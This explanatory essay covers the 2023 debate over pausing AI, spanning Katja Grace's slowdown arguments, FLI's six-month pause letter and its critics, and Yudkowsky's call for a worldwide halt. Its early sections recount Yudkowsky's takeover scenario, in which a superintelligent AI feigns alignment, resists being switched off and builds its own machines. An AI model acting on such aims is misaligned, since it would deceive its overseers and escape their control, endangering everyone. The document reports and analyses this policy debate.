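# Pause or shutdown: the 2023 debate among AI safety advocates

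## What AI safety advocates argued about slowing AI before March 2023

The 2023 pause debate took place among people who feared that artificial intelligence (AI) might kill everyone. Most of them thought a few companies were building powerful systems faster than anyone could learn to control them, but they disagreed about the remedy. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked laboratories to stop their largest projects for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the danger for two decades, answered that only an indefinite worldwide halt would be enough. Before that spring, few of these people had publicly asked for any stop, and many of their reasons for holding back later became arguments against a pause.

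### Training runs and the fear of superintelligence

A system such as ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, which computers adjust repeatedly until the system does well on its training data. This process is called a training run. Developers choose the data and the procedure, but they do not write the system's behaviour line by line, and they can learn little about it by examining the numbers afterwards.

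Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of computation, called compute, mostly on chips called graphics processing units (GPUs). Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, need the most compute, so few companies can afford to build them. Compute is also hard to hide. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) points out that a company that has just spent $100 million on computers needs a while to raise $1 billion for bigger ones, and that other people would probably notice a suspicious buyer. This is why most proposals to stop AI focus on large training runs.

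Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. The leading companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) describes as AI that can do anything a human can. A superintelligence would far exceed people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of what he called lethalities, Yudkowsky argued that AI was likely to cause human extinction. He assumed that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, and that almost any goal gives it reason to gather resources and keep people from switching it off. He also argued that AI is not limited to human ability, since AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the game Go after about a day of playing against itself. A system far more capable than people could also stop depending on them. In his example,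 it emails DNA sequences to a firm that makes proteins to order, persuades someone to mix the results, and obtains microscopic machines that can build whatever else it needs.

Yudkowsky's argument depends mostly on what he calls the "first critical try". Engineers normally learn from failures, but a failure with a system that can kill everyone would leave nobody to learn from it. Tests on weaker systems may miss the problems that matter, because some of them, such as a system pretending to be aligned, appear only once the system is clever enough to pretend. He expects that people would solve alignment if they had a century and unlimited retries. He would also accept an imperfect result, such as a powerful, useful system with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

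Many people worried about AI put the danger far below near certainty. Katja Grace (2022) reports in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity. People informally call such an estimate p(doom). Someone at 10% and someone near certainty can both want AI to slow down, but they will not accept the same sacrifices to slow it.

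### The advocates and the laboratories

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, including nuclear weapons and AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, spent most of its history on alignment theory, and by the end of 2020 had concluded its latest research push had largely failed. Much of the argument took place on two websites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Yudkowsky started LessWrong for "rationalists", people who want to reason better. The Effective Altruism Forum serves a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them had chosen to focus on AI risk.

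The three companies that matter most on the other side of the debate had all received money from safety advocates. DeepMind is a London laboratory that Google owns. OpenAI, in San Francisco, released ChatGPT in November 2022. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of FLI, invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, and Alexander recalls that the article announcing it presented the company as a way to stop AI from destroying the world.

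The two groups also shared staff and friends. In an August 2022 essay, read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), Alexander compared this to an imagined "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace went to the same parties. He noted that two of the biggest AI safety teams worked inside DeepMind and OpenAI. These teams were not large. OpenAI had about 7 researchers on its scalable alignment team and about 400 employees, according to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023). OpenAI wanted to hire more such researchers but could not find them, according to the essay, which did not accuse the company of bad faith.

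### Why few advocates asked for a slowdown

These friendships gave safety advocates a reason to stay silent. One objection to agitating for slower progress, in Grace's summary of Alexander's account, was that it would "defect" against the people building AI, whose goodwill helped keep safety on the agenda inside the laboratories. Grace also cites Yudkowsky on the worry that spreading fear would alienate the leading companies.

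Another objection was that a campaign in the United States would mostly slow American companies, and mainly the careful ones, so China or a less scrupulous American firm would develop advanced AI first. A worldwide agreement could in theory solve this, but most people Grace talked to thought it hopeless.

Advocates also feared looking like cranks. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher whom Grace quotes, expected a push for regulation to fail because voters and politicians like new technology and the jobs it brings. He thought the push would also lead AI researchers to see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". Some of the reluctance was more personal, since many advocates loved technology and disliked opposing it, and some hoped that a safe AGI would arrive soon enough to extend their own lives.

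A few people argued that moving quickly was safer. They thought safety research might work best on systems similar to the dangerous ones, and if so, a laboratory with a lead should wait to slow down until it was close to building them.

Grace agreed with lc, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, that slowing AI had been something like a taboo subject. Her evidence, as she acknowledged, came from her own part of the field, and people in Washington may have talked differently. Alexander's 2022 essay had already acknowledged the case for slowing AI, noting that the European Union's ban on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power had effectively stopped those industries.

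### "Death with Dignity" and Grace's reply to the objections

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". It appeared around April Fools' Day, but few readers took its argument for a joke. As summarised in Jeffrey Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), the post argued that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work, so people should try to maximise the log odds of survival and think of this as dying with dignity. Log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of survival. When p is tiny, each doubling of it adds about the same amount to the log odds, so a project that raises the chance from one in a thousand to two in a thousand is worth doing even though everybody will probably die anyway.

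Ladish accepted the goal for the sake of argument but found the framing demotivating. A more practical reply, *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)* (2022), asked how likely alignment had to be to fail before advocates should tell people to work on something else.

Yudkowsky did not propose stopping AI development in 2022 because he expected other developers to continue if the leading ones stopped. If DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, he wrote in the April post, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. *AGI Ruin* argues more generally that because GPUs are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, five other companies will be able to build a lethal system two years after the first can. Restraint by the leading companies would therefore only delay the danger, and doing more would require a complete halt to progress in both hardware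 and software "across the whole Earth". In 2023 Yudkowsky demanded as policy the same halt he had cited a year earlier as a reason for despair.

Grace's post of 22 December 2022 addressed the objections one by one. She used "slowing down" to mean less progress overall, a shift of effort towards safer work, or a halt to particular kinds of research until people could be confident they were safe. She did not consider this radical, because societies already hold back valuable technologies out of caution, such as human cloning and geoengineering. American regulators also banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year.

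Her treatment of the race is the most useful part. Suppose two players each choose whether to build AI. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds gives up 1 unit, and one who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. Now suppose that if either player builds, AI may destroy everything, in which case both lose 10 units. The first player's expected payoffs are then as follows:

| Chance of doom if anyone builds | Both build | Only you build | Only the other builds | Neither builds |
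|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | +9 | −10 | 0 |
| 50% | −6 | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |

With these payoffs, a player should always build if there is no chance of doom and never build if doom is certain. Building stops being worthwhile once the chance of doom passes 45% if the other player doesn't build, or at 90% if they do. At 50%, a player should therefore do whatever the other player does.

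Grace warns that the numbers are invented. The biggest distortion is that extinction counts as a loss of only 10 units, when it is surely worse. If it counts as a loss of 1,000, the first threshold falls below 1%. The second stays the same, because a second builder adds no danger in this game. So even people with a low p(doom) should be willing to abstain if they trust the other side to abstain, and should race if they don't. The argument then depends on whether anyone can make a believable promise to stop, which can't be determined from the game.

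Grace also built a spreadsheet model in which each player divides effort between safety and speed, and some of one player's safety work helps the other. In one example, unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the opponent puts all its effort into speed. The player's best move is still to put everything into safety, because half of that work reaches the opponent, who is going to win. Different inputs give different answers, and Grace claims only that the case for racing is far from obvious.

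She was impatient with the assumption that nobody could talk to anyone in China. She had recently written to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia, perhaps a hundred had answered, and the exchange had gone much as it did with Americans. She didn't think it was a betrayal to ask friends in the laboratories for caution, since many of them also thought AI might be catastrophic. Even a short delay seemed valuable to her because public opinion and relations between countries can change a great deal in a year. She guessed that slowing AI was a good idea, but said she could go either way on particular measures and mainly asked people to think about it.

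### OpenAI's statement of February 2023

OpenAI, an AI laboratory, raised the possibility of slowing development in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, released on 24 February 2023. OpenAI said it might "at some point" be important for outsiders to review future systems before training began, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast their compute grew. It asked for public standards on when to stop a training run, wanted governments to have insight into runs above a certain scale, and expected that developers would need to slow down together at critical junctures. It did not think stopping AGI forever was possible or desirable.

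OpenAI planned to continue for now. It argued that releasing a series of gradually stronger systems lets society adapt and lets developers learn from mistakes while the stakes are low, which would leave fewer situations with only one chance to get things right. This is a direct answer to *AGI Ruin*, and the disagreement is over whether lessons from weak systems still hold for strong ones. *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, by Lovely, also quotes Altman's argument for hurrying, which was that reaching AGI sooner would leave less of a compute overhang, a stock of unused hardware that could allow a sudden jump in capability.

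Alexander compared OpenAI's statement to a promise by ExxonMobil to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. He wrote that companies building harmless chatbots still use up the time alignment researchers have. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of superintelligence had moved from 2043 to 2031, which left those researchers eight years instead of the twenty they had expected, though he thought the forecasters had probably overreacted. He doubted that any laboratory could build a lead and later use it to work on safety, since rivals had matched OpenAI's language models within months. He also argued that if OpenAI really wanted gradual release, it would wait for society to adapt to one system before launching the next. He still advised his readers to thank the company and hold it to its word.

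Some people doubted that AGI was close enough to plan for. In *Don't "Plan for AGI" Yet*, Bashir (2023) argued that ChatGPT and similar systems had fundamental limitations and suggested that it might be better to drop the term "AGI".

### Five questions about any proposal to stop

OpenAI's sentence about compute included no date, size or enforcer. Anyone who wanted to turn that sentence or Grace's much broader list into a demand had to answer five questions.

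1. How long does the stop last? A time-limited pause runs for a stated period, such as six months. An indefinite halt is worldwide and has no end date; Yudkowsky's word for it is "shutdown".
2. Which systems does it cover? It could take in most AI research or only training runs above some size.
3. What ends it? The calendar may, or a test of safety. A conditional pause begins or ends when a stated condition is met, as with Grace's halt until people can be confident that a kind of system is safe.
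4. Who enforces it? Companies can restrain themselves, chip makers can refuse to sell, and governments can legislate. A moratorium is a stop that governments impose or agree on, whatever its length.
5. With what force? The possibilities run from public reproach through fines and export controls to armed action against a country that refuses. Alexander's 2022 essay, which discussed open hostility to AI companies, ruled out anything violent or illegal.

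"Moderate" and "maximalist" describe the answers, and neither was the name of an organised camp. The journalist Sigal Samuel used a term close to "moderate" in *The case for slowing down AI*, a Vox article of March 2023 that presents two options, not building "the doom machine" or, "more moderately", slowing progress. By that usage, even a very long slowdown is moderate. The labels fit proposals better than people, since somebody can sign a call for a short pause while believing that only a long one would be enough.

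OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The company reported that the model scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor had scored around the bottom tenth. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) said laboratories should not train any model more powerful than GPT-4.

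## The open letter for a six-month pause, March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) quotes OpenAI's February statement that outside review and limits on compute may be important "at some point" and replies, "We agree. That point is now." It calls on AI laboratories to immediately pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

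The open letter argued for a pause because companies were racing to build systems that nobody, including their creators, could understand, predict or reliably control. It asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take over all the jobs and perhaps one day replace humanity, and said that "unelected tech leaders" should not make those decisions.

### The terms of the pause

A pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" requires a way to measure power. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), dated 31 March, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) suggested using the total computation that goes into a training run, which it said most researchers accept as a good proxy. A pause could then cover every run above some threshold, but FLI didn't name a figure. OpenAI had not published how much compute GPT-4 took, so only OpenAI knew exactly where the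 limit lay. FLI's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) includes an outside estimate that GPT-4's training took about eight times as much compute as the next largest model's and about seventy times as much as GPT-3's.

The pause would have required very few companies to stop any work. FLI exempted most AI research and every system already on the market, and it encouraged laboratories to keep improving their existing models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, counted at most four organisations that could train a model more powerful than GPT-4 in the next six months.

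Those companies would at first police themselves. FLI wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", but, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, it did not explain how anyone would verify the pause. FLI said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies failed to act quickly. It didn't say how long governments should wait, which should go first, or what they should do to a company that refused, so the letter offered no means of enforcement beyond the embarrassment of breaking a public promise.

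Laboratories and independent experts would spend the pause writing shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system built under them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

The letter also lists what governments should set up, and FLI expanded most of the list into seven recommendations in *Policymaking in the Pause*, published on 12 April. The recommendation most relevant to a pause is to regulate access to computing power. Governments would let a company use large amounts of specialised computing power only after it had completed a risk assessment. They would also monitor data centres, make suppliers of chips and cloud computing check who their customers were, and regulate the chips so that built-in software could alert officials to an unauthorised training run. FLI thought this practicable because training a model such as GPT-4 requires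 thousands of specialised chips for months, and the industry that supplies them is highly centralised. Governments could not have used these controls to verify the immediate pause that FLI wanted, because none of them existed in March 2023.

The other six recommendations deal mostly with systems that companies already sell or soon will:

- Independent auditors would have to certify general-purpose systems before release.
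- Each country would set up an AI agency with powers of enforcement.
- Developers of general-purpose systems would be strictly liable for harm, which means that a victim would not have to prove negligence.
- Companies would watermark their models so that they could trace leaks. Somebody had leaked LLaMA, a language model from Meta, a few weeks earlier.
- Governments would spend much more on safety research. FLI cited an estimate of about 100 people working on it full time, in a year when private investment in AI came to nearly $100 billion.
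- New standards would help people recognise AI-generated content and tell when they were talking to a chatbot.

FLI admitted that governments might not manage all this in six months, but argued that a pause would "hold the moving target still" while they began.

### Six months, or until the systems are safe?

Within a month, FLI had described the length of the pause in three ways. The letter called for "at least 6 months", and the FAQ described a time-limited pause of six months. *Policymaking in the Pause* described a conditional one, saying that FLI had called on laboratories to pause "until they have protocols in place" to ensure safety beyond a reasonable doubt.

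The difference matters if the six months end before anyone finishes the protocols. Training would then resume under the FAQ's description of the pause, but not under the policy paper's. The letter doesn't settle the matter, since it asks laboratories to write protocols during the pause but doesn't make further training conditional on them. However, it states in bold type that developers should build powerful AI "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. Anyone who treats that principle as a rule would have to keep waiting after the six months end if those conditions were not met.

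The letter's test of safety "beyond a reasonable doubt" might have taken a long time to meet. It is the standard of proof for a criminal conviction. FLI claimed in a footnote that there was ample precedent for it, citing an OECD principle that AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". That is a much weaker test, which cars pass even though they kill people. If the makers of GPT-4 could not understand or predict it, as FLI believed, it is hard to see how anyone could have certified a more powerful system by the end of September.

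Mowshowitz supported the letter but worried most about its burden of proof, which he thought was "not so far from a de facto ban". He objected mainly to requiring developers to be confident that a system's effects will be positive. They would have to show that a new model would be good for employment, the news and politics as well as unlikely to kill everyone, and he doubted that any technology with wide social effects could pass. He would have asked them to be certain that a system could be contained and posed no risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. This test is narrower but hardly easier, because "certain" is stronger than "confident". Elsewhere in the same post, he settles for a set of very robust checks.

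Mowshowitz thought it was reasonable to want a full halt, if not immediately then fairly soon, and wished that people who wanted one would say so. Robin Hanson, an economist who opposed the letter and saw little danger, made the related point that only an indefinite pause could ensure safety.

Mowshowitz is right about the letter's safety standard. But the letter does not make meeting that standard a condition for resuming work, so it still calls for a time-limited pause, even though the standard would suit an indefinite one. This vagueness made it easier for people with very different aims to sign.

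### Publication and signatures

The letter is dated 22 March 2023, but it became public about a week later. DAIR (2023), a research institute that criticised it, dates its publication to Tuesday 28 March. Stein-Perlman's (2023) link to it on the Effective Altruism Forum, posted as *FLI open letter*, is timestamped 04:04 on 29 March, which was still the evening of the 28th in America if the forum uses universal time. FLI had been gathering signatures privately for weeks, and somebody shared the letter on social media before FLI was ready.

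The early release also let in false signatures, which FLI said people had added "maliciously". According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, which cites a report in Vice, the false signatures included those of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping, the president of China. FLI tightened its checks and vouched for the prominent names at the top of the list.

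Counts of the signatures vary widely, and the safest is the later total on the letter's web page, 31,810. Fortune reported over 1,100 on 29 March. On 31 March DAIR reported more than 2,000, while the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (Akhil 2023) claimed over 30,000. The policy paper gave "over 20,000" in April, and an FLI PDF of the letter lists 27,565 on 5 May. Mowshowitz mentions a backlog of signatures awaiting processing, so the newsletter probably included names that FLI had not yet checked. The same may be true of the figure of more than 50,000 that two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave that spring.

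### The signatories and their motives

FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting several AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of some other nonprofits. The other signatories learned of it when FLI asked them to sign.

Bengio had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. Communications of the ACM quotes him as saying that machines had passed "a critical threshold" because they could now converse with people and pretend to be human. Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, compared AI to nuclear power. The Chernobyl accident destroyed lives and ruined the nuclear industry, and he did not want the same to happen to his field.

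Elon Musk attracted the most attention of the signatories. He had left OpenAI in 2018, and his foundation was FLI's largest listed donor in 2021, when it gave about $4.2 million. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI researcher at New York University, complained of corporate irresponsibility and a lack of regulation. Emad Mostaque signed too, although his company, Stability AI, built AI models.

Several signatories belonged to the circle that had feared AI for years. Jaan Tallinn defended the letter on the BBC and made clear he was worried about extinction. Victoria Krakovna, who had co-founded FLI with Tallinn, worked at DeepMind, one of the few laboratories a pause might have affected. Two of her DeepMind colleagues also signed. Connor Leahy, who ran the safety company Conjecture, did not agree with all of the letter but considered it a good reality check. Katja Grace, who had made the case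 for slowing AI in December, was leaning towards signing when Mowshowitz wrote.

Nate Soares, the executive director of MIRI, signed the letter because he considered it a step in the right direction, though he wanted far more than it asked for. He agreed more closely with Yudkowsky, his colleague at MIRI, than with the letter. Yudkowsky was glad that others were signing but refused to sign because he thought six months was too little.

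The chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign.

The best evidence about the less famous signatories is *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper for a course at MIT. The two students emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory at MIT, a total of 143 people. Thirty-seven contributed, 21 in interviews and the rest through online forms. The paper was not peer-reviewed, and those who replied may differ from those who didn't, but the interviewees read and approved what the students wrote about them.

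Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not expect an AI apocalypse. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, thought FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. Moshe Vardi, another computer scientist, "disagreed with almost every line". One had not read the whole letter. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not want OpenAI to stop what it was doing.

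These signatories signed mostly because they thought AI was developing too fast and wanted to draw attention to it. Perilli saw the letter as the only way to get so much attention from journalists and regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, didn't expect a thousand signatures to change anything, but he thought regulators might. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, hoped the letter would give companies "some cover" for being careful, since a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals.

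The interviewees worried mainly about the near future. Most mentioned job losses, and several talked about misinformation, fraud and the power of a few large companies. Winfield was angry about the low pay and lack of psychological support for the people who screen disturbing material online. A few had fears closer to Yudkowsky's. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, feared a future with "only one shot at getting something right". The software researcher James Koppel did not think anyone could safely build a system more powerful than GPT-4, and said that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to try.

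The sample is too small to show what proportion of the signatories held each view, but some of the experts whose names gave the letter authority neither expected the pause to happen nor thought it was the right remedy. The number of signatures is therefore poor evidence of support for even a short pause.

### The reply from AI ethics researchers

The letter's first footnote first cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. A "stochastic parrot" is a program that strings words together by probability without understanding them. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, criticized the letter in the statement that DAIR published on 31 March. They dismissed "powerful digital minds" as imaginary and accused FLI of spreading fear and exaggerating what AI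 could do. They also argued that longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is among the most important moral tasks, drew attention away from people whom AI companies were already harming.

They were concerned about the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without consent, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to take responsibility for what their products produce. They also pointed out that FLI had listed eugenics among the technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects, although it had already harmed people.

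Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell went too far in claiming that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms" from AI. The letter asked for liability laws and for ways to identify synthetic media, and the four agreed with the second request. They had a better case against the pause itself, which would have left every existing system in use.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make this objection in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. FLI warned of machines flooding the world with propaganda, but Kapoor and Narayanan thought the more serious problem was people trusting chatbots that make mistakes. The news site CNET used an automated tool to draft 77 articles on personal finance and later found errors in 41 of them. FLI asked whether machines should take all the jobs, while companies were already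 using artists' work without payment and hiring people for less than $2 an hour to filter toxic text for ChatGPT. A pause on new training would not help any of these people. Kapoor and Narayanan also suspected that talk of fearsome machines helped the companies as advertising and as an excuse for secrecy.

FLI replied that concerns about present and future harms were "not mutually exclusive", and pointed to its work on the European Union's AI Act and other rules. Its newsletter of 31 March had argued for the pause with a list of harms that included bias, disinformation, lost jobs and environmental damage, but not extinction. Many of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed also shared these worries. The ethics researchers' concerns were therefore closer to those of many signatories than to those of FLI, which wrote the letter.

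Mowshowitz disliked the letter's combination of job losses and human extinction for the opposite reason. He thought the two needed very different responses, and that using job losses to justify a pause weakened the case based on extinction. He was confident FLI had combined them on purpose, since stopping large training runs was the one available step that could prepare for both. He noted that few of the people who cared mainly about present harms supported the letter.

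Commentators also disagreed about whether stopping large training runs would contain the danger. Kapoor and Narayanan thought it wouldn't, because larger models no longer accounted for most of the progress. They expected new abilities and risks to come from the thousands of applications that developers were connecting to existing models, and a version of LLaMA roughly as capable as GPT-3 already ran on a 2020 laptop. Mowshowitz agreed that nobody could control what people built on a model once it was publicly available. He concluded that training, which few could afford, was the only stage worth controlling. Both positions make sense, and which is stronger depends on whether the worst dangers come from existing models or from larger ones not yet built.

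### Would a six-month pause have worked?

Even Mowshowitz expected a pause to have very little direct effect. OpenAI could have used the six months to gather data, refine GPT-4 and improve its methods, and then trained a better GPT-5 than it could have at the start. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, which suggests that the company could have agreed to much of the pause with little change to its plans.

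Mowshowitz thought the value of a pause lay in the practice, because companies that had once stopped together would find it easier to believe they could do so again when it mattered more. Grace's game from the previous December supports him up to a point, since its players lack trust and a first agreement that requires little sacrifice might create some. But a company's promise to give up almost nothing is weak evidence of what it will do when it has a lot to lose.

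Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, worried that an early alarm would make people less likely to listen to a later one. Others feared a compute overhang, though Mowshowitz thought six months was too short for that to matter. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked why FLI had not chosen six weeks or six years, Mowshowitz answered that six weeks would achieve nothing and that nobody would agree to six years.

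Some critics saw the letter as a favour to OpenAI's competitors. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, pointed out that a limit set at GPT-4 mainly restrained OpenAI, while others, including many that employed the signatories, could go on improving their products. FLI answered that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody would win by building a system they could not control. This doesn't fully meet the objection, because if the estimate in FLI's own policy paper was right, the developer of the largest model after GPT-4 could have trained its successor with about eight times as much compute without breaking the pause. Mowshowitz's answer was more convincing. He wasn't sure that OpenAI was ahead in the ways that mattered, and he thought a lead that six months could erase was not worth much.

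Many people doubted that anyone could enforce a pause. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist who signed on the first day, told Murray, who writes for the University of California, that he doubted whether a real pause was possible. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued that the laboratories would never stop unless governments made them, and that governments should not. The economist Tyler Cowen warned that temporary government programmes often become permanent. Mowshowitz conceded that a lasting ban would need very intrusive enforcement, but replied that nobody was proposing to enforce this first step politically. He was mistaken, because FLI had asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not pause quickly.

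The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave the Asilomar conference of 1975 as an example of a successful pause. Scientists had stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and at the conference they agreed on rules for resuming them safely. Asilomar is a good precedent for a short pause that ends with rules, but the researchers there had already chosen to stop, and the AI companies had not. On 30 May 2023, FLI reported "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown" in *FLI on a Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps*.

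## Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide halt, March and April 2023

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the open letter in TIME on 29 March 2023. He called a six-month moratorium "better than no moratorium" and said he respected everyone who had signed, including his colleague Nate Soares. But he thought the letter understated the danger, and he wanted governments to stop all large training runs worldwide, with no end date.

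### Why six months was too short

The letter had warned about AI that is "human-competitive". Yudkowsky was worried about what happens once AI is smarter than people, and he thought a laboratory might cross that line without noticing. His argument has four steps:

1. Building a superhuman AI with anything like present methods will most likely kill everyone on Earth, because nobody knows how to make such a system care about people.
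2. Nobody will learn from the first failure, because it will leave no survivors.
3. Making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years or more. The field needed over 60 years to reach its current abilities, and Yudkowsky guessed that safety would need at least half as long.
4. A six-month pause therefore covers about a sixtieth of the necessary time, after which companies go back to building the thing that kills everyone.

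Yudkowsky used "safe" to mean only that the system doesn't kill everybody. He thought people could in principle survive building a superhuman AI, given careful preparation and new scientific insights, but he saw no sign of either. OpenAI hoped that a future AI would do the alignment research, a plan he thought should make any sensible person panic, and he wrote that DeepMind had no plan at all.

The argument depends mostly on its first step, which Yudkowsky asserted more than he argued for. He offered comparisons, such as a ten-year-old playing chess against a top computer program, or the 11th century fighting the 21st. He had given his reasons in *AGI Ruin*, but the article includes only a line about AI having other uses for the atoms in our bodies. Readers who didn't already share his fear would have found little in the article to persuade them.

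The 30-year figure is a guess by analogy, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it much. If safety work took only five years, six months would still be just a tenth of that time.

A short pause could still help if it made a longer one easier, as Mowshowitz hoped. Yudkowsky didn't deny this, and he had reason to welcome it, since he had said in 2022 that any gain in the odds of survival counts. His complaint was partly about honesty. Friends had told him that people outside the AI industry tended to say maybe nobody should build AGI when they first heard about the risk of extinction. He thought they deserved to hear how bad the situation was, not that six months would fix it. To show how insiders talked among themselves, he quoted an email from his partner about a little girl, Nina, who had just lost a tooth and who they feared would never grow up.

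His friends' reports also explain why he now demanded a policy he had dismissed as hopeless a year earlier. He told an interviewer the next day that he had assumed a halt had no popular support, that he might have been wrong, and that it seemed "to lack dignity" not even to say what ought to happen. The interviewer asked why he didn't wait for a more frightening model, since GPT-4 was not dangerous. Yudkowsky had never claimed GPT-4 was dangerous, and he thought GPT-5 probably wouldn't end the world either. But he thought companies might by then have built such systems into everything, which would make it harder to stop. Algorithms would also keep improving under any limit on compute, so a later, higher limit would leave less time before the systems became dangerous.

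Yudkowsky also worried that nobody can tell whether an AI is conscious, though he said the danger he described did not depend on this. He thought that if GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had on GPT-3, nobody could justifiably keep saying it was "probably not self-aware".

### What he wanted governments to do

Yudkowsky wrote that many AI researchers expect a catastrophe but keep working because others would go on without them. Their situation is much like the game in Grace's post, with players who have no reason to trust one another. He wanted the rest of humanity to stop all the researchers at once.

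Yudkowsky's proposed moratorium on new large training runs would be indefinite and worldwide, with no exceptions for governments or armies. If the United States went first, it would have to convince China that it wasn't seeking an advantage. He might have allowed one exception, for AI trained solely on problems in biology and not on text from the internet, but he would drop it if it complicated matters.

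Governments would also shut down the large GPU clusters on which companies train their most powerful models, and set a ceiling on the compute anyone could use for training. They would lower the ceiling over the years, because better algorithms get more out of the same compute. If, for example, algorithms halved the necessary compute every year, a ceiling fixed at the size of GPT-4's training run would after five years permit a model that would have taken 32 times as much compute as GPT-4 in 2023.

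Yudkowsky wanted multinational agreements to keep the banned work from moving abroad, and he wanted governments to track every GPU sold. FLI asked for similar monitoring in its policy paper two weeks later, but to make companies complete a risk assessment before a large training run rather than to prevent such runs altogether.

Last, Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, member countries should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought they should do this even if the country might respond with nuclear weapons.

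Yudkowsky's answers to the five questions about any stop differ from the letter's on every point:

| Question | The open letter | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| How long does it last? | At least six months | No end date |
| Which systems does it cover? | New models more powerful than GPT-4 | All large training runs, and the clusters that could run them |
| What ends it? | The calendar, or finished safety protocols, depending on which FLI document one reads | No stated condition |
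| Who enforces it? | The companies, then governments if the companies are slow | An alliance of governments, against members and non-members |
| With what force? | None stated | Law and sanctions, up to an airstrike on a nuclear-armed country |

The halt would presumably end when somebody had solved alignment, but Yudkowsky did not write this down as a condition, and he told his interviewer that nobody would solve it in a few years. He would have spent the time trying to make people smarter so that they could work on the problem. He called this a Hail Mary pass, though a less hopeless one than building a very smart AI straight away. This plan also explains why he considered an exception for biology.

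Yudkowsky didn't specify how large a training run or cluster would have to be for the ban to apply, or who would order a strike. MIRI later took up such details in a draft treaty. One LessWrong commenter thought he should have worked out a proper proposal with policy experts before mentioning airstrikes to millions of lay readers.

### The nuclear sentence

In his most controversial sentence, Yudkowsky called for diplomats to state explicitly that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". In the same sentence, he called for allied nuclear powers to be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

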